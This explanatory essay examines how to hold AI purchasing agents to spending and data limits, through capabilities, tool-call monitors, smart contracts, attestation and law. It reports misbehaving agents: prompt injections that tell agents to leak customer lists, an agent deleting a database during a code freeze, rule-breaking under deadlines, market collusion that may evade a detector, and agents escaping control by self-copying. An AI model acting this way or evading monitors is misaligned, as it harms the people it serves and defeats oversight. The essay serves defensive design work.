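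Capabilities are one way to grant narrow powers. A capability is an unforgeable token that identifies something and lets its holder use it. An ordinary permission system checks who is making a request and looks up what that person may do, so an agent using the manager's login can do everything she can. A capability system checks only whether the agent holds the right token. The manager might give the agent a token for a $2,500 account that can pay only the three shops, and no token for the customer list.

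This matters when a shop's page contains hidden instructions for visiting agents to email the firm's customer list. An agent with the manager's login has to recognise the trick, but one without a token for the list can't read the list even if the trick works. Capabilities are close to the encapsulation on which Miller and Drexler based their markets, and Miller later became one of the best-known advocates of capabilities.

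Limiting an agent to a small set of powers works better for narrow jobs than for broad jobs. In the review by Hong and colleagues, 5 of the 25 tests for specialised agents had checkable rules that applied to every task, but none of the 55 tests for general-purpose agents did. An agent asked to "organise the office move" may need to sign contracts, read the lease and message the whole staff, and the manager can't know in advance which of these powers it will use.

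Powers that are harmless separately can also be dangerous together. The manager might let the agent read the firm's files to find out where the chairs should go, and let it message shops to ask about delivery. With both powers, it can send the files to the shops. She could add a rule against messaging a shop after reading a file, or give the two powers to separate agents and let only the delivery address pass between them.

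## Which technical mechanisms can hold an agent to its limits?

The office manager now has a mandate that a program can check. It sets a budget of $2,500, lists three approved shops and requires her approval for any payment over $1,500. Pasting these terms into the agent's prompt wouldn't enforce them. In July 2025 an agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, although it had acknowledged the instruction to leave the database alone. *Bounded Loops* (2026) points out that the software that carried out the agent's commands did not enforce the freeze.

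### Checking every tool call

A reference monitor checks every action before allowing it. The manager's monitor would sit between the agent and its tools and check each tool call against the mandate and the running totals. If every payment goes through the monitor, tricking the model can't make the agent exceed the budget. The agent could bypass the monitor if it had another way to pay, such as a card saved in its browser. The manager also still has to trust the monitor's code, the policy and the facts the monitor relies on, such as the warranty in Deskline's listing.

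*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor whose rules name a tool and set conditions on its arguments. The monitor blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first policy from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more about the job. An SMT solver, a program that solves logic problems, then compares the new policy with the old one. A change that only removes permissions takes effect at once, but one that adds permissions needs approval. Only 6% of changes needed approval in the tests. If a fake review on Harlow's page leads the model to propose paying a fourth seller, the solver will flag the added permission and the manager can refuse it.

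Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with malicious instructions hidden in the data that agents read. Progent cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%, even when every added permission was approved automatically, and to zero when a person reviewed the policies. But Progent checks only tool calls, as *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) notes, so it wouldn't stop an attack that makes the agent tell the manager something false.

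Rules about arguments also can't take into account why an agent is using a value. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) gives the example of an email address that belongs to a genuine contact in some tasks and is the attacker's chosen target in others. A list of allowed recipients must either include the address, which lets the attack through, or exclude it, which blocks the genuine tasks.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, deals with this by tracking where each value came from. Based on the description in *CaMeLoT* (2026), a chair purchase would work roughly like this:

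1. A planning model reads the manager's request, but not the shops' pages, and writes a short program that fetches the listings, compares them and places an order.
2. A second model, which can't use tools, reads the pages and extracts values such as a price of $120.
3. An interpreter runs the program and labels each value with its source.
4. Before each tool call, a policy looks at the arguments and their labels and allows or denies the call.

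A hidden instruction on Harlow's page can change an extracted value, which could make a bad chair look good, but it can't add a step that emails the firm's customer list to Harlow. *CaMeLoT* adds checks on the program before it runs.

*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) describes a monitor that records which types of action an agent has taken and blocks forbidden combinations, such as reading the firm's files and then messaging a shop. Muruaga tested it by inserting the attacker's tool call directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the result did not depend on the model falling for a trick. Data theft on AgentDojo fell from between 75% and 100%, depending on the setting, to zero. However, the list of forbidden combinations has to be complete. In another test, removing one pair raised data theft from zero to 39.9%. The monitor also keeps no record between sessions, so an attacker can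 succeed by spreading a theft over two sessions.

These protections can make the agent less useful. The rows below measure slightly different things, so they are only roughly comparable.

| Monitor | Tested by | Attacks that got through | Legitimate work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progent | Shi and colleagues, on AgentDojo | 1.0% | About the same as without it |
| Progent | *Agent-Sentry*, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 11.6% | 93.7% allowed |
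| Progent | *Agent-Sentry*, on its own tasks | 2.3% | 69.2% allowed |
| CaMeL | *Agent-Sentry*, on AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 0.7% | 31.0% allowed |
| Muruaga's monitor | Muruaga, on AgentDojo | 0% (data theft only) | 8.6 to 13.9 points fewer tasks completed |

CaMeL's 31.0% is probably at the low end, because it comes from the developers of a rival system, Agent-Sentry, who used a broader set of tasks. *ConfGuard* (2026) reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks on AgentDojo alone. The smaller loss in Muruaga's test is for a version that let a simulated person approve sensitive actions. The limits should reduce success less for the chair purchase than for most of these tasks, because the manager knows in advance which tools and sellers the purchase requires.

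A monitor can also be broken without anyone noticing. *Bounded Loops* reports that its own enforcement had a defect even though everything an operator could inspect looked correct. According to the paper, asking which test would fail if someone deleted the enforcement would have exposed the defect.

### One budget for many agents

If the agent starts twenty sub-agents to look for bargains and gives each a $500 limit, together they can spend $10,000, four times the manager's budget.

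She could divide the $2,500 equally instead, but then each sub-agent would have $125 and might not be able to afford one chair. *Agent Contracts* (2026) proposes dividing most of the budget, holding back a reserve of 10% to 15%, and returning any unspent money to a common pool. Alternatively, all twenty can draw on a single budget, but they may overspend it if they order at the same time. If $700 is left and two sub-agents check the balance at the same moment, each may place a $480 order, for a total of $960.

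*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 cases in which agents overran their budgets, mostly by running up bills for AI models, and links 11 entries to this kind of race between sub-agents. In Khan's experiment, sub-agents sharing an unprotected counter overspent in all 30 runs. When the software let only one sub-agent at a time check the balance and spend from it, none of the 30 runs went over.

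Agents can exceed a limit even when they can see how much is left. In *Global Coherence*, Heng (2026) gave teams of three agents a joint limit of 20 commands. The teams exceeded it in all five runs without a live count and in four out of five with one. They never exceeded it when the surrounding software refused the 21st command. Five runs is a small sample, but the design guarantees the last result.

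The accounting code needs testing too. *Concordat* (2026) describes a system that subtracts a sub-agent's budget from its parent's, so that the two can't spend the same money. An early version accepted negative amounts, so an agent could give a sub-agent a budget of minus $500 and end up with $500 more than it started with. The developers have since fixed this.

*Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) examines a subtler problem caused by payments that time out. Suppose one sub-agent sends Northgate $1,320 and the connection drops. The software assumes the payment failed and returns the $1,320 to the budget. A second sub-agent then buys ten chairs for $2,400 in two orders. If the first payment goes through after all, the two sub-agents have spent $3,720 in total.

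The remedy is to keep counting an uncertain payment as spent until there is reliable evidence that it failed. Under that rule, the second sub-agent would have had only $1,180 to spend. But some money may stay locked for a long time, or permanently if nobody can establish what happened.

### Accounts that refuse to pay

If the agent's operator runs the monitor, the operator can also switch it off. A smart-contract account holds both the money and the limits on spending it. ERC-4337, a standard for the Ethereum blockchain, lets such an account apply its own rules to a request before carrying it out.

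The manager could put $2,500 of stablecoins in such an account and give the agent a key with limited powers. To pay, the agent signs a request that names a payee and an amount. The contract checks the signature, the date and whether the payee is one of the three shops. It also requires the manager's signature for any payment over $1,500. The account can never pay out more than it holds, even if an attacker controls the agent. But *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026) warns that if the agent holds the account's only unrestricted key, all the protection depends on keeping that key secret.

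The contract can check the agent's payments but not what they are for, so it would let the agent pay Harlow $480 for either children's chairs or a desk. An oracle, a service that feeds outside data to a smart contract, could report what the agent ordered or whether the goods arrived. The contract could then hold the payment until the delivery company's website reports delivery. But Allen and colleagues point out that an oracle can show only that data came from a particular website, and the website may be wrong.

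The manager has to trust the contract's author, because attackers have repeatedly exploited mistakes in contract code and nobody can simply reverse a blockchain payment. Complex rules are also expensive, since every computer that validates the blockchain has to run them. And a blockchain is public by default, so the shops could look up her budget.

Withdrawing permission takes time as well. In an example from *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026), a user revokes an agent's trading rights while a $50,000 trade is pending. The revocation takes about 20 blocks (batches of transactions) to become final, and it stops the trade only because the contract holds every trade for 64 blocks.

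### Stopping an agent partway

A circuit breaker suspends an agent when its behaviour looks abnormal, for example when it spends unusually fast. Allen and colleagues contrast breakers with spending caps, which apply before any harm occurs. A breaker needs time to notice a problem and act, and the agent can keep spending in the meantime:

spending before the stop = spending rate × delay

Suppose the manager has set no overall cap, and a fault makes each of the twenty sub-agents order a $240 chair every minute. Together they spend $4,800 a minute, so a breaker that takes 90 seconds to react allows $7,200 of orders. The loss is proportional to both the delay and the number of sub-agents, so doubling the number of sub-agents would cancel the benefit of halving the delay. With only $2,500 in the account, the money would run out after about half a minute, before the breaker reacted.

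In *The Bureaucracy of Speed*, Parakhin (2026) simulated how many calls an agent could make after its owner revoked its credential. With a credential that lasted 60 time steps, an agent making 100 calls per step could make up to 6,000. When the agent had to renew the credential after every 50 calls, it could make at most 50, however fast it worked. That is a much better limit for fast agents, although 50 calls can still do a lot of harm if each is a large payment.

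Designs vary in what triggers a breaker. *AgentCity* (2026) freezes an agent that makes more than 40 tool calls or sends more than 120 messages on a task, and keeps the agent's memory for people to inspect. More than three freezes within 20 minutes stop the whole project. *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) proposes starting with milder measures, such as higher transaction costs or rate limits for the fastest agents, and pausing all non-essential activity only as a last resort. Low thresholds also stop legitimate work, since an agent comparing chairs at three shops could easily make more than 40 calls.

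*Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) explains that only prevention works when detecting a problem and reacting to it take longer than the harm itself. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a compulsory delay before each transaction, which gives people and circuit breakers longer to respond. The manager could easily accept an hour's delay on an order for chairs, but a trading firm probably couldn't accept that delay on a trade.

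For this purchase, a breaker would mostly help with things the budget doesn't cover, such as an agent that sends Deskline hundreds of messages.

### Showing a stranger which code ran

The manager can inspect a monitor that she runs herself. If she rents an agent from an operator she doesn't know, she has only the operator's word that the monitor is on. Deskline has the same problem if it wants to know, before it sets stock aside, that an order went through a monitor.

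A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that can certify which code it is running. The operator loads the monitor into the TEE, and the manager sends it her encrypted mandate. For each order the monitor approves, the TEE issues an attestation, a signed statement that ties the order to a fingerprint of the code. Deskline checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of a monitor it has already examined. If both checks pass, Deskline knows that this code approved the order and that the operator didn't tamper with the code. The TEE also keeps the operator from reading the manager's budget.

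TEEs can now run both small monitors and AI models with little slowdown. Allen and colleagues report that Nvidia's version slows a model with 8 billion parameters by less than 7%, and one with 70 billion hardly at all.

In return, everyone has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which could in principle certify a fake TEE. They also have to trust the data centre to keep intruders away from the machines, because most current server designs aren't built to withstand physical attacks. Researchers have broken trusted hardware several times, sometimes with software alone.

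Even a TEE that works perfectly shows only which code ran, not whether that code is any good. If the monitor contained the negative-budget mistake, the TEE would still certify its approvals. If the operator keeps its code secret, Deskline gets the fingerprint of a program it has never seen.

### Proving that an order is within the mandate

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true and reveals nothing else about the data behind it. Suppose Deskline wants to know that a $1,000 order is within the agent's budget, but the manager doesn't want to reveal the budget because Deskline might raise its prices. She first publishes a commitment, a scrambled value that fixes the budget without disclosing it. The agent then produces a proof of this statement:

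amount already spent + $1,000 ≤ committed budget

Deskline's software can check the proof quickly. People have to trust the cryptography and the software that built the proof, but not a chip manufacturer. However, the proof covers only the numbers that went into it. If the agent left out the $1,320 it spent at Northgate, it could prove that it had spent nothing so far. To prevent this, someone would have to keep a purchase record that the agent can't edit and tie the proof to that record.

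Proving a sum like this takes little computation, but proving that a particular AI model produced a particular answer still takes a great deal. Allen and colleagues, writing in August 2026, call the amount prohibitive. They cite an older benchmark in which a powerful cloud server took about a minute to prove one run of a network with 18 million parameters, a tiny fraction of the number in a leading model.

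Newer systems such as zkLLM and DeepProve can prove complete runs of language models, but Allen and colleagues regard DeepProve as early-stage and say long inputs remain difficult. Most of these systems round the model's numbers to make the computation easier to prove, so the proved answer can differ from the one the model would normally give.

A method that needs less computation spot-checks the model's internal calculations and adds only milliseconds. It can catch a provider that secretly substitutes a cheaper model, but it isn't yet secure against a provider that fabricates the whole record.

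A proof of the model's computation would be of little use to the manager, even if it were free. It would show that the advertised model had picked Harlow's chairs, but she would still have to check whether the chairs were suitable.

### A model that audits secret code

Allen and colleagues describe two further problems with using proofs to vouch for an agent. First, a proof about a program applies to a fixed piece of code, so Deskline could receive a valid proof that some program never overspends while the agent placing the order runs a different one. Second, many of the properties a shop cares about, such as having no known security flaws, are too open-ended to state as equations.

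They suggest having an AI model audit the code inside a TEE:

1. The operator loads its secret code into a TEE along with an auditing model.
2. The model looks for known flaws, unsafe components and hidden back doors, and gives the code a score.
3. The TEE signs the score together with the code's fingerprint. The code never leaves the TEE.
4. The live agent also runs in a TEE, which attaches the same fingerprint to its orders.
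5. Deskline checks that the two fingerprints match and decides whether the score is high enough.

This keeps the code private and ties the audit to the agent actually placing the order. But a dishonest operator could write code that passes the audit while hiding a back door, perhaps by trying thousands of versions on a copy of the auditing model until one passed. Allen and colleagues list the reliability of such audits as an open research question. An agent's behaviour also depends heavily on its AI model, and reading the code around the model reveals little about what the model will do.

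### Deposits at stake

Some results take too much work to prove in advance. A deposit lets such a result stand unless somebody shows it is wrong. Suppose the manager's agent pays a comparison service to run a published program on the three shops' catalogues and list the cheapest chairs that meet her terms. The service locks $500 in a smart contract. Anyone who runs the program and gets a different answer has a day to challenge the result and must also put up a deposit.

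Rerunning the whole program would take too much computation for the contract, so it narrows the dispute to a single step. Both sides commit to a record of the computer's memory after every step. The contract requests the state at the halfway point. If the two sides agree there, the disagreement is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. Each round halves the range, so a dispute over a million steps takes about 20 rounds. The contract then runs the disputed step itself and takes the deposit of whoever got it wrong.

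The deposit has to be large enough to make cheating unprofitable. If Harlow secretly pays the service $200 to favour its chairs, and there is a 25% chance that somebody challenges the result, the service's expected loss is only $125 (25% of the $500 deposit). The deposit would have to exceed $800. The manager also has to trust that at least one honest party is checking, and that everyone can get the same catalogue data.

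The method works less well for AI models. Different processors round numbers differently, so two honest parties can get slightly different answers from the same model. Some schemes make every computer do the arithmetic in the same order, while another, called TAO, accepts differences within measured limits. Either way, the contract can determine only whether the service ran the program correctly, so it can't settle the manager's complaint if the program ran correctly but the chairs are uncomfortable.

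### Sharing out the chair mandate

No single mechanism covers the whole mandate, but most of its terms have a fairly simple one that fits.

| Term | Mechanism | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| $2,500 in total | An account that holds only $2,500 | The agent can use another account |
| Three approved shops | A list of payees in the account | An approved shop sends the wrong goods |
| Approval above $1,500 | The manager's signature | The agent splits the order |
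| Ten chairs with a five-year warranty | A monitor that reads each order | The listing is wrong |
| Nothing after 18 December | An expiry date in the account | A payment sent earlier completes late |
| No customer data sent to shops | A monitor that blocks the combination | The agent starts a new session |

A bank card with the same limits could replace the blockchain account if the manager trusts the bank to apply them. She has little need for attestation or proofs while she runs the agent and monitor herself. They become more useful when the operator is a stranger, or when a shop won't take her word for what the agent is allowed to do.

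Harlow's children's chairs would still get through. The best protection against that mistake is probably to hold the order briefly and send the manager a picture of the chairs.

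## Why enforce limits through cryptography rather than law?

The office manager could do without most of these mechanisms. She could sign a contract that forbids the agent's operator from spending more than $2,500, and sue if the agent overspends. Most business between people works this way, so treating agents differently needs a reason.

### Prevention and sanction

Prevention enforces a rule by making the forbidden action impossible, and sanction enforces it by penalizing whoever breaks it, after the fact. A device that stops a van's engine from taking it above 60 miles an hour prevents speeding, while a speed-camera fine punishes it.

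The legal scholar Lawrence Lessig drew lawyers' attention to how software can prevent actions. In *Code* (1999), he described four forces that regulate behaviour: law, social norms, markets and architecture, meaning everything people have built into the physical or digital world. Online, the architecture is software. Lessig's phrase "code is law" means that software can serve as a law by determining what its users can do.

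Computer scientists drew a similar distinction while studying rules for groups of programs. In the early 1990s, Andrew Jones and Marek Sergot used the word "regimentation" for designing a system so that its members can't break the rules. Later researchers contrast this with "enforcement", their term for detecting a violation and reacting to it. *Norm Monitoring under Partial Action Observability* (2015) points out that regimenting every action is often difficult or impossible. According to *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025), the rules in older multi-agent systems were formal constraints outside the agents, whereas agents built on language models get many of their rules as ordinary text.

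Cryptography and law can each be used for both prevention and sanction, as can an ordinary company's software.

| | Prevention | Sanction |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A court freezes an account before the money leaves | A court awards damages |
| A company's software | A bank's server refuses a payment | A marketplace suspends a seller |
| Cryptography | A smart contract can't pay an unlisted shop | A smart contract takes a cheat's deposit |

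### The argument from vague rules

Allen and colleagues start with the expectations people leave unstated. Nobody has to tell a human lawyer that inventing a court case would ruin an otherwise good argument, but developers have to train an AI lawyer not to do it. Contracts also have gaps, and they work because people usually behave as expected and a court or a platform can step in when something goes wrong.

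Allen and colleagues argue that agents don't follow all the unwritten rules that people do, and respond less to financial, legal and reputational consequences. Rules for agents should therefore be exact enough to take literally and hold without a powerful central party to enforce them. Cryptocurrencies already work roughly like this. Cryptography makes some kinds of cheating impossible, and deposits or fees make others too expensive.

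This conclusion combines two claims that need separate evidence. A rule can be exact without enforcing itself, as with a posted speed limit. Allen and colleagues offer little evidence that agents respond less to consequences. Some of them have a commercial interest in the conclusion. Several work for blockchain companies, and one of the survey's two editors is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, which supplies smart contracts with outside data.

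Another reason to prefer cryptography is speed, which matters regardless of how agents respond to rules. A dispute over a $480 order can take months to settle, and an agent could repeat the same fraud thousands of times in the meantime. A smart contract that won't release the money stops the first fraud and all the later ones.

A smart contract also works the same way wherever the parties are, while suing a seller abroad over $480 will probably cost more than $480. De Filippi, Mannan and Reijers (2024) explain in *Blockchain Technology and the Rule of Code* that no single government can change or erase what is on a public blockchain.

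Finally, a promise is more credible if the person making it can't break it. The workshop that hesitates to cut wood for a custom order can start at once if the buyer's money is locked in a contract until the chairs arrive. Allen and colleagues give an example from trading. A conventional exchange can promise, under threat of legal action, not to look at customers' orders before placing its own. Some of the firms that assemble Ethereum's batches of transactions instead run their code in trusted hardware (TEEs), so that others can check which code handled the orders. Nearly half of Ethereum's batches now come from such hardware.

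### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker analysed crime in 1968 as a choice made by people who compare costs and benefits. In the simplest version, a penalty deters someone only if

chance of being caught × penalty > gain from breaking the rule

Suppose a seller's agent can take $1,000 for chairs it will never send, and has a 25% chance of being caught. The penalty has to exceed $4,000 for the fraud to lose money on average. The table shows what happens if the agent has already moved the $1,000 out of reach.

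| Who pays the penalty | Penalty | Expected loss | Enough to deter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent, from a wallet holding $300 | $300 | $75 | No |
| The agent, from a deposit of $4,500 | $4,500 | $1,125 | Yes |
| An operator with plenty of money | $6,000 | $1,500 | Yes |

A court could fine the first agent a million dollars and still collect only $300. Even if the agent were certain to be caught, the fine wouldn't deter it, because $300 is less than $1,000. Economists call someone in this position judgment-proof. People can be judgment-proof too, but a person with no money may still fear prison and can't start again the next day under a new identity.

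The deposit works, but it ties up more than four times the value of the order. Tracing the agent to its operator is cheaper if the operator has assets that a court can reach. Holding the buyer's payment until delivery removes the gain from not delivering, so the chance of detection no longer matters.

The calculation assumes that whoever decides whether to cheat cares about the penalty. An operator probably does, and researchers can test whether a language model acts as if it cares.

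### Do agents follow rules that nobody enforces?

*Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (Okamoto, Erol and Erol, 2026) tested 12 models as a company's purchasing assistant, which had to buy toner from one of five suppliers. Its instructions included an environmental regulation that favoured certified suppliers, but the cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and the cheapest uncertified one $2,800. The researchers varied the wording of the regulation and what the assistant knew about fines, and ran each combination 25 times.

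Depending on the model, the assistant chose a certified supplier between 43.5% and 89.5% of the time. These rates understate how well the models followed the law, because in a third of the combinations the assistant was told that certification wasn't mandatory, and in another third the prompt mentioned the regulation without a clear command. When the regulation plainly required certified suppliers and the prompt mentioned no fine, 10 of the 12 models complied every time.

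Adding a fine could reduce compliance. The smallest fine was $2,400, with an "unlikely" audit. Using an uncertified supplier saved the same amount, so breaking the rule was profitable on average unless an audit was certain. When this fine was added to the plain command, Gemini 3 Flash's compliance fell from 100% to 34% and Gemma 4's from 100% to 48%, although five models still complied every time. With a $7,200 fine and a "likely" audit, Gemini's compliance returned to 100%. Okamoto and colleagues compare this to a study of daycare centres by Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, in which more parents collected their children late after the centres introduced a fine, seemingly because they treated it as a price.

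News that another company had been fined also had a large effect. With the vaguer wording and the small fine, it raised Grok 4.1 Fast's compliance rate from 8% to 92%.

Deadlines reduced compliance the most. Under the same vague wording and small fine, every model's compliance fell to 9% or less when an employee said the order was urgent. Adding an instruction to follow all laws whatever the user asked brought only one model, Qwen 3.5 Flash, back to 100%.

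These results are better evidence for using exact rules than for the claim that agents ignore consequences. Several models responded to fines much as Becker's theory predicts, and the daycare study tested human parents, not agents. Okamoto and colleagues didn't give human buyers the same task, so their experiment can't show whether agents respond less to fines than people do.

*Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) further supports exact rules. It compared an agent's behaviour with its instructions as the agent helped people reflect. Rules that could be checked by counting changed what the agent did, but rules about its manner had little effect. For example, the agent challenged people about 1% of the time whether or not its instructions asked it to. It followed even the countable rules less reliably as sessions went on. Early in a session, 82% of replies kept within a two-sentence limit,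 compared with 62% after the fifteenth turn.

### Stated rules against enforced rules

A written instruction makes a forbidden action less likely but doesn't block it, as *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) points out. Three experiments from 2026 measured the effect of blocking or punishing such actions.

*If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary* (2026) gave agents six rules for handling private data. In one version the agent had to apply the rules itself, and in another a monitor also applied them. The written rules led agents to reveal less in their final answers but did little to keep protected data from reaching the model. Enforcement by the monitor raised the share of results that one judge rated both safe and useful from 22.0% to 58.9%. But in *AIRGuard* (2026), which tested agents against attacks, enforcement lowered a measure of usefulness from 86% to 75%.

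*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) studied collusion in a Cournot market, in which firms choose how much to produce and prices fall as total output rises. Two firms run by AI models made the same two products, and each could make a different one more cheaply. The firms couldn't talk, but they could divide the market by each producing only its cheaper product.

The study copies a 2024 experiment by Lin and colleagues in which two firms could earn more by dividing the market than by competing. Each product cost one firm $40 a unit and the other $50, and its price was $100 minus half the total number of units sold. If each firm kept to the product that cost it $40, it could sell 60 units at $70 and earn $1,800 a round. If the firms competed on both products, each would earn about $1,444, or about $356 less.

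Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran the market 90 times under each of three sets of rules. The first had no rule against collusion. The second put a written ban in the firms' prompts. The third used a program that checked for signs of a divided market, issued a warning and then imposed fines of 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, and could also suspend a firm. Using the numbers from the original experiment, a 35% fine on a $1,800 profit is $630, which would deter a firm if the chance of a fine in each round was above about 56%. For a 100% fine, the chance would only have to be above about 20%.

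| Experiment | What counts as failure | No rule | Rule stated | Rule enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, difficult cases | Exposed data or a forbidden action | Not given | 74.9% | 0.9% |
| *AIRGuard* | Attack succeeds | 22% | 17% | 4% |
| Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues | Severe collusion | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

In the market experiment, stating a rule helped a little, but enforcing it with sanctions helped much more. The firms could still produce whatever they liked, and the program took action in 81 of the 90 runs. These agents therefore did respond to penalties, at least when the penalties were large, quick and visible in their prompts, which counts against the claim that agents barely respond to consequences.

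The market result may also overstate the effect of fines. The firms that faced fines got regular notices that advised them to make both products and reported their progress. The written ban didn't include these notices. The program also checked for some of the same signs that the researchers later used to measure collusion, so a firm could have improved its score just by learning to avoid detection.

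### Would better-trained models need less enforcement?

The case for enforcement would be weaker if developers could train models to follow rules reliably, but so far it is hard to tell in advance which models will follow them. Okamoto and colleagues found that neither benchmark scores nor developers' descriptions of their training predicted compliance. In the Cournot market, the written ban reduced collusion between two copies of Grok-4 Fast but increased it between two copies of GPT-5 Mini.

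More capable models may even be better at exploiting weak rules. *PAVE* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which agents could join a group that punished freeloaders or one that didn't. Models trained to reason chose the group without punishment and exploited it, while GPT-4o joined the other group and cooperated. None of these experiments tested the leading models of late 2026, which may well behave better.

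Even a very reliable agent that breaks a rule once in 10,000 purchases will break it about 100 times in a million. A shop also can't see which model a stranger's agent uses, and even a perfectly obedient agent will cheat if its principal tells it to and its training allows it. Better training does reduce the enforcement needed for small, reversible mistakes, where a refund may cost less than checking every order.

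### Who controls the enforcement

These experiments didn't require cryptography. The researchers ran the enforcement programs themselves, just as the manager could run a monitor on her own computer. The experiments support enforcing rules outside the model, but they don't show that a blockchain does this better than a bank's server.

The choice between cryptography and law matters when people don't trust whoever controls the server. De Filippi and colleagues distinguish "rule by code", where a company uses software to control its users and can change the software when it likes, from the "rule of code", where the same rules bind everyone, including the people who wrote them. The distinction follows an older one between rule by law, where a ruler uses the law but isn't bound by it, and the rule of law, where the ruler has to obey it too.

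A marketplace that holds a buyer's payment until delivery is an example of rule by code. The buyer and seller have to trust the marketplace not to change its terms halfway through. A smart contract that nobody can alter removes that risk. Its rules are also public, stable and the same for everyone, as people want laws to be.

De Filippi and colleagues don't think cryptographic enforcement makes rules good. A smart contract can apply an unfair rule to everyone equally. Many supposedly decentralised systems also depend on a few people who hold most of the votes or share the keys needed to change the code, so users have only changed whom they have to trust.

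### When the code is wrong

The best-known failure of self-enforcing code is The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum. In 2016 it raised over $150 million in less than a month. Its code paid investors before reducing their balances, so an attacker's program could request the same money repeatedly before the contract recorded the first payment. The attacker took about a third of the fund, and the code allowed every withdrawal.

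For several weeks, a delay built into the contract kept the attacker from spending the money. In that time, most of the people running Ethereum's computers agreed to install new software that returned the money to the investors. Some refused because they thought changing the record broke the system's central promise. This split, called a fork, left their version running separately as Ethereum Classic.

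The fork shows that people can overrule a blockchain if enough of them agree, but they won't do that for a $480 order. Developers can also limit the damage by putting little money in a new contract, delaying large withdrawals and keeping a key that lets them replace faulty code. The key brings back the problem of trust, because whoever holds it can also replace code that works.

AI makes mistakes in code more dangerous. Allen and colleagues report that agents built on general-purpose models wrote attacks that would have taken more than $4.6 million from a test collection of smart contracts. They also cite evidence that Anthropic's Mythos model can find and exploit previously unknown software flaws on its own. AI systems have also produced new results in cryptography, so a scheme that has withstood years of human attack may not be safe from AI.

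Defenders can use the same models to find flaws first, but two recent benchmarks give opposite results on which side benefits more. Models were better at repairing flaws than exploiting them in BountyBench, but better at exploiting them in EVMBench. A search that finds no attack doesn't prove that none exists. Developers can't repair a contract that nobody can change, so they need to find its flaws before they release it.

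### What code can't excuse, see or undo

A limit enforced by code allows only the exceptions its programmers planned for. *Governing Governance* (2017) gives the example of a driver who needs to break the speed limit in an emergency. If a pipe bursts at night and the plumber charges $3,000, an agent with a hard limit of $2,500 can't pay. Under a limit backed only by sanctions, the agent could pay and its operator could explain later.

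The contract could allow for emergencies by accepting a larger payment if two senior staff sign it. This only helps when both can be reached, and an attacker could get around the limit by tricking them. Prevention therefore suits limits that almost never need an exception, such as a ban on sending the customer list to a shop. It is much less suited to judging what someone meant, because a smart contract can only run its code, while a court can consider both sides' intentions and whether one deceived the other.

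Code also depends on outside data, and an oracle that passes on a delivery company's report doesn't show whether the chairs arrived undamaged. An AI model could decide from photographs, although the seller might try to fool it. The contract would carry out the decision automatically, but the decision would be a matter of judgement.

Because blockchain payments are final, a victim of fraud may have no remedy. De Filippi and colleagues point out that court officers can break down a door to seize goods but can't take assets out of a smart contract unless its code allows it.

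Finality also makes the promise valuable, because a seller can ship at once if it knows that nobody will take the money back. The buyer and seller can compromise by holding the payment for a week after delivery, then making it final. This protects the buyer from faults that appear in the first week, provided someone can submit proof that the contract can check.

### Agents that nobody can stop

The most serious objection is that cryptography could keep an agent running after everyone wants it to stop. Allen and colleagues call such a system an unstoppable autonomous agent. Someone might build one deliberately, or an ordinary agent might escape its operator and copy itself. If it held its own keys, earned its own money and paid for its own computing, there might be no operator to punish or account to freeze.

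The same tools can help criminals trust one another. Allen and colleagues describe a smart contract that pays a reward for a crime without either side having to know who the other is. The criminal first commits to some detail of the plan without revealing it, then discloses it after the crime. An AI model compares the detail with news reports, and the contract pays if they match.

A wallet alone doesn't make an agent unstoppable. Allen and colleagues distinguish an agent's ability to make its own decisions from its ability to resist being shut down. A smart contract can resist shutdown because thousands of computers run it, but an AI model needs far more computing power, and whoever owns its servers can usually switch them off. In older tests they cite, models could copy themselves on a single machine but couldn't complete the whole process of spreading to rented servers, partly because they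 struggled with identity checks. Models have improved since then, so those results offer only limited reassurance.

A government can have trouble stopping code that has no operator. Tornado Cash, for example, is a set of smart contracts that mix users' cryptocurrency to hide where it came from. In August 2022 the US Treasury banned Americans from using it, alleging that North Korean hackers had laundered money through it. The website went down and the authorities arrested a developer, but the contracts kept running. According to De Filippi and colleagues, people deposited over $1.9 billion in the first half of 2024. The Treasury lifted the ban in 2025.

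A designer can reduce this risk by giving agents limits that nobody can break, but not the power to survive alone. For example, the manager's account can refuse to pay unlisted shops, under limits the agent can't change. The manager can still cut the agent off at any time by withdrawing the money and closing the account.

Zou argues in *Code* that blockchains aren't outside the law. Karen Yeung's *Regulation by Blockchain* (2019) separates systems that threaten the rule of law, which she expects states to act against, from those that make ordinary dealings cheaper, for example by reducing the cost of checking that people keep their promises. An account that holds a buyer's money until her chairs arrive is of the second kind.

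## What can law do that code cannot?

The office manager's account paid Harlow for four children's chairs because the order passed every check. She has no further remedy through the account, but she still has a legal claim.

### What a court could do about the chairs

In US sales law, a seller who describes goods promises that they will match the description. If a seller listed chairs as office chairs, a judge could look at a photo, read the seat height and decide that no office worker would call them that. The judge wouldn't need an existing rule about seat heights, because a judge can consider what the description was for.

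A court can also award more than the purchase price. Suppose one of the chairs collapses and an employee's treatment costs $20,000. A smart contract could return only the money locked in it, perhaps the $480. A judge who found Harlow responsible could order it to pay the whole bill out of its other assets.

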